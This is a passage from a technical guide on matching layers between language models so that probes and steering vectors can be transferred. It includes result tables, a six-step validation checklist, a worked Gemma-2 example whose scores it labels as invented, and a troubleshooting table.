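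Steering was much more sensitive. The table gives the truthfulness results. The steering effect is the rise in the log-likelihood of the true answer relative to the best false one. A step of 0.06 in depth is two layers in Llama and Qwen, which have 32 layers, and three in Gemma, which has 48.

| Relative depth | Llama: probe | Llama: steering | Qwen: probe | Qwen: steering | Gemma: probe | Gemma: steering |
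|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.13 | 0.89 | −0.02 | 0.87 | 0.06 | 0.82 | 0.01 |
| 0.25 | 0.93 | 0.31 | 0.92 | 0.20 | 0.89 | 0.13 |
| 0.31 | 0.95 | 0.46 | 0.93 | 0.27 | 0.93 | 0.25 |
| 0.38 | 0.96 | 0.43 | 0.94 | 0.31 | 0.95 | 0.37 |
| 0.44 | 0.96 | 0.33 | 0.96 | 0.60 | 0.97 | 0.56 |
| 0.50 | 0.96 | 0.19 | 0.97 | 0.56 | 0.97 | 0.38 |
| 0.56 | 0.95 | 0.12 | 0.97 | 0.29 | 0.96 | 0.05 |
| 0.63 | 0.95 | 0.07 | 0.96 | 0.12 | 0.96 | 0.05 |
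| 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.04 | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.03 |
| 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.01 | 0.95 | 0.14 | 0.95 | 0.03 |

In Gemma, moving from layer 21 to layer 27 lowers the probe's AUC by 0.004 but removes 92% of the steering effect, so a probe sweep can't locate the layer for a steering vector. Moving three layers in either direction removes about a third of the steering effect. In Qwen, layer 12 gives half the effect of layer 14.

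A matching rule can be applied exactly and still pick a poor layer for steering. Truthfulness steering works best at layer 10 in Llama. Qwen has the same number of layers, so every rule based on layer counts matches this to layer 10 in Qwen. Relative depth matches it to layer 15 in Gemma. At those layers, Qwen's and Gemma's own steering vectors have less than half the effect they have at their best layers.

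Sadeghi and Becker set the steering strength separately at each layer, so the rows are only roughly comparable. In Llama, they allowed about 15 times as much side effect on unrelated text at layer 28 as at layer 4. Weaker steering may explain some of the small effect in early layers, but not the small effect in late ones.

The first layers are risky for both probes and steering. Gemma's probe for whether the model can answer a question has an AUC of 0.89 at layer 12 but 0.65 at layer 6, a loss of 61% of its above-chance performance. Probes still work well in the last layers, but how well steering works there depends on the concept. Truthfulness steering has almost no effect there, while sentiment steering in Qwen is strongest at layer 28, the last layer tested.

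An earlier study, *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024), found less variation between concepts. It swept all layers on validation data, and the best steering layer was nearly the same for many datasets. That layer was 13 of 32 in Llama-2-7b-Chat and 21 of 40 in Qwen-1.5-14b-Chat. Matching by relative depth would pair Llama's layer 13 with Qwen's layer 16, five layers too early. Matching by distance from the last layer gives layer 21, but one pair of models is little evidence for that rule.

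### What happens to transferred tools

Few researchers have taken a tool from one model and tested it at a range of layers in another. Vitenko did this with a direction that shortens reasoning, moving it from layer 20 of Qwen3-1.7B to Qwen3-8B. The proportional rule gives layer 26 of 36. The direction had similar effects at layers 22 to 30 but was too weak at layer 18. This suggests a tolerance of about four layers either way, or a tenth of the model's depth, but Vitenko describes the sweep only in words, without figures.

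In *SuperAI*, Dou, Shi and colleagues (2026) compared layer pairs with weak, medium and the best alignment scores for each host model. They inserted a small network into one layer of the frozen host and trained it both to answer correctly and to imitate activations mapped from 15 specialist models. The table shows the gain, in points, in the average score across 15 subject areas. It also includes a version trained only on the answers for comparison.

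| Host model | Answers only | Weak pair | Medium pair | Best pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 3.9 | 4.4 | 6.8 | 7.5 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 1.3 | 2.8 | 4.2 | 5.1 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 4.2 | 5.5 | 8.7 | 9.9 |

The weak pairs keep more than half the total gain, but much of that gain comes from training on the answers. Compared with training on the answers alone, the weak pair adds 0.5 points in Llama and the best pair adds 3.6. Medium and best pairs differ by about as much as the results vary between training runs. Dou and colleagues ranked the pairs by score, not by distance, so we can't tell from their results how many layers off a weak pair is.

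The alignment scores hardly differ. Llama's weak pair scores 0.907 and its best pair 0.931, while Pythia's weak pair scores 0.964. A fixed threshold such as "above 0.9" would accept all of them, so scores are only useful for ranking layers within one pair of models.

Two other studies offer only weak evidence that the layer hardly matters. In *Can Abstract Concepts from LLM Improve SLM Performance?*, Tandon (2025) copied steering vectors from three larger models into seven smaller ones, matching layers by number and steering all shared layers at once. The 63 comparisons include 36 gains, 24 losses and three ties, with an average change of 0.07 points, although Tandon reports consistent gains. The unsteered baseline varies much more. Qwen2-7B scores 28.1% on a mathematics test in one set of runs and 20.3% in another, a difference Tandon attributes mostly to different machines.

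Huang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-model Transferability among Large Language Models on the Platonic Representations of Concepts*, treat the layer as a setting to tune. They find that transferred vectors are as sensitive to their settings as native ones. Their transferred vectors also work almost exactly as well as the native ones, but the way they fitted the map guarantees much of this. They fitted it on the same texts that define the steering vector. Let S and T hold the source and target activations on those texts, one row per text, and let the row vector a take the mean of the positive texts minus the mean of the negative ones. With fewer texts than the source layer has neurons, a regression can usually fit every row exactly, so SW = T, and

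$$(aS)W = a(SW) = aT$$

The transferred vector aSW is then the target's own vector aT, whichever two layers the researcher chose. Huang and colleagues used at most 1,000 pairs of texts per concept, and the narrowest of their three main models has 3,584 neurons per layer. In all 42 comparisons on multiple-choice questions, the transferred vector came within 2.1 points of the target's own vector.

They also fitted maps on texts about a different concept, which is a fairer test. In one of the six transfers, vectors that make a model give harmful answers still worked 94% of the time. In the other five, they worked 32% to 64% of the time, compared with 88% to 100% for native vectors.

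### Six checks, in order

1. Use separate data to fit the map, to choose the layer and to report the score. Reusing the texts that built the tool can make a transfer succeed by construction, as it did for Huang and colleagues. Reusing the data that chose the layer makes the score too high. If eight layers are equally good and each score has a standard error of 3.5 points, the highest of the eight will be about 5 points too high on average, or somewhat less if the layers share prompts. Dou and colleagues fit their alignment on training prompts and rank layer pairs on held-out ones.

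2. Sweep the neighbouring layers. This catches a layer that won by luck, and it also catches a layer that is unusually bad. Gemma's probe for whether it can answer a question has an AUC of 0.89 at layer 12, 0.86 at layer 15 and 0.93 at layer 18. A researcher who tried only layer 15 would have underestimated the whole region.

3. Run three controls: a map fitted on shuffled input pairs, a random direction of the same strength, and a layer drawn at random. The shuffle, which Gröger and colleagues use to calibrate similarity scores, catches a method that works without any correspondence between the models. The random direction catches effects that any push of that size would cause, and the random layer shows whether the match matters at all. Controls can also mislead. Qwen2-7B chose the answers that favour cooperation with other AIs 9% of the time, and 11% with its own steering vector. With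 a vector sent through a random matrix, it did so about half the time. The random push had moved the model's two-way choices towards a coin flip.

4. Compare with the native baseline at the same layer and with the same side effect. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) uses a convenient scale, on which the unsteered model scores 0, the model with its own vectors scores 1, and a negative score means harm. The comparison catches a wrong diagnosis. If the native tool also fails at a layer, a better match won't help there.

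5. Match and map in both directions. Search from the source layer to the target, then from the chosen target layer back. If the search returns to a source layer far from the start, the match probably lies on a plateau of similar layers. Then send the vector to the target and back, and compare it with the original. A low cosine similarity means that the maps lost the direction. Fit the two maps separately, because maps trained to undo each other pass this test too easily.

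6. Test on the inputs that the tool will meet. Matches found on one kind of text may not hold on another, and maps have the same problem. On reasoning, Vitenko's describing and rebuilding models explain only 30% of the variance in Qwen3-1.7B, less than half of what they explain on web and chat text. Through the maps to Qwen3-8B, they explain 23%. The moved steering direction still shortened reasoning, so a poor fit is a warning and not a verdict.

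Vitenko also set the criteria for a successful transfer in advance, so that the results could not influence them. The token saving had to be within five points of the source model's, detected doubt had to fall by at least 85%, and the accuracy change could be at most one point worse than the source model's.

### Worked example: layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B

Suppose a researcher has a probe and a steering vector for formal writing at layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B and wants to use both in Gemma-2-9B. The candidate layers below are real, but all the scores are invented.

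In Chen and colleagues' numbering, layer 20 is the state after 20 blocks, so code that counts blocks from 0 would read the state one block too late if it took block 20's output. The candidates in the 9B model are layer 32 by relative depth, 33 by SVCCA, 36 by counting back and 20 by layer number, the one Bello and colleagues used.

In Sadeghi and Becker's Gemma-3 model, steering was about a third less effective three layers from the best layer, so the window of layers to test should reach at least that far. Three layers on either side of 32 and 33 gives layers 29 to 36, which also includes the counting-back candidate. The researcher also tests layer 20 and a randomly drawn layer, 11.

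The researcher collects 16,000 formal and informal texts that were not used to build the probe or the steering vector, and sets aside 3,200 of them to choose the ridge penalty. Running each model once on the texts gives all the activations. At four bytes per number, the activations from each layer of the 9B model take up about 230 megabytes. For each of the ten target layers, the researcher fits one map from the 9B model to the 2B model to transfer the probe, and another in the opposite direction to transfer the steering vector.

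To choose the layer, the researcher scores the moved tools and the 9B model's own tools on 200 prompts set aside for this purpose. The researcher sets the steering strength so that every vector changes the predictions on unrelated text by the same amount. The steering columns give the rise in the share of formal answers, in percentage points.

| Layer of the 9B model | Probe AUC, moved | Probe AUC, native | Steering, moved | Steering, native |
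|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 (random) | 0.84 | 0.90 | 3 | 12 |
| 20 (same number) | 0.90 | 0.95 | 18 | 52 |
| 29 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 33 | 57 |
| 30 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 37 | 58 |
| 31 | 0.93 | 0.96 | 43 | 59 |
| 32 (relative depth) | 0.93 | 0.96 | 45 | 58 |
| 33 (SVCCA) | 0.93 | 0.96 | 44 | 56 |
| 34 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 36 | 47 |
| 35 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 24 | 33 |
| 36 (counting back) | 0.92 | 0.95 | 16 | 23 |

The probe would work almost anywhere from layer 20 upwards. For steering, the standard error with 200 prompts is about 3.5 points, which is too large to separate layers 31 to 33, so the researcher uses layer 32, the middle of the three.

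The moved vector has a similarly weak effect at layers 20 and 36, but for different reasons. At layer 20 the native vector works well and the moved one has only a third of its effect, so layer 20 is a poor counterpart to the source layer. At layer 36 the moved vector has 70% of the native vector's effect, but the native effect is small. Layer 36 may correspond well enough to the source layer and still be a bad place to steer.

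The match passes the checks below. In the controls at layer 32, a random direction raises the share of formal answers by 2 points, and a vector sent through a map fitted on shuffled pairs raises it by 1. Searching back from layer 32 with mutual k-NN returns layer 20 of the 2B model, with layers 19 and 21 scoring almost as high.

In the final test, on 500 new prompts, the moved vector scores 41 points and the native one 57, so the transfer keeps 72% of the effect. The drop from 45 to 41 is expected, because 45 was the best score among several layers. On chat messages, where the researcher plans to use the vector, the scores are 29 and 55, so the transfer keeps only 53%. This is probably because the 16,000 texts used to fit the maps contained no chat messages. The researcher should add some and refit the maps before looking for another layer.

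### Signs of failure

A bad map between two models' activations can be mistaken for a bad layer match. *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps* reports a steering test from Llama-3.2-1B to Llama-3.2-3B in which two baselines used the same relative-depth match, but one succeeded on 2% of prompts and the other on 83%. The table therefore also lists causes of failure other than the layer match.

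| Sign | Likely cause | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| The moved probe is near chance and the native one works | The steering law carried the probe, or the map had too few texts | Use the transpose of the reverse map and check its error on new texts |
| The moved vector fails across the whole window and the native one works | The map doesn't carry this direction | Refit on texts in which the concept varies, other than those that built the vector |
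| Native and moved tools both fail at the layer | The layer is unsuitable for this tool | Move to a layer where the native tool works |
| The score jumps between neighbouring layers | Too few test prompts, or one unusual layer | Add prompts and pick the middle of a stable stretch |
| A random direction does as well | The push is too strong, or the measure drifts towards chance | Lower the strength and compare at equal side effects |
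| A map from shuffled pairs does as well | Training the map does the work, whatever the two layers share | Discard the result as evidence of a match |
| All moved vectors have the same side effect | Someone added the map's offset to them | Drop the offset and scale the vectors again |
| The search back returns a distant layer | A run of near-identical layers | Report a range, or use mutual k-NN |
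| The tool works on web text and fails in use | The inputs differ | Add the intended inputs to the map's texts and repeat the sweep |

### When to rebuild the tool instead

Most probes and simple steering vectors take less compute to rebuild in the target model than to transfer. Sadeghi and Becker built each model's sentiment directions from 1,000 labelled reviews, while their maps between models needed 16,000 texts run through both. One run of the target model also gives the activations at every layer, so researchers can build the probe or vector at each layer and pick the best without matching layers. Counting only runs of the target model, the maps start to save compute after about 16 tools that each need 1,000 texts.

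Moving a tool makes more sense when the tool takes a lot of training, as sparse autoencoders and Vitenko's describing models do. Vitenko expects maps to take far fewer resources than training new describing models, but did not measure the difference. Moving a tool is also the only option when the labelled data are lost or private.

It is better to rebuild the tool in the target model if you still have the data that made it and rebuilding takes fewer runs of the target model than fitting a map. Otherwise, it is better to match the layers and move the tool, but you still need at least one tool built directly in the target model to compare against.
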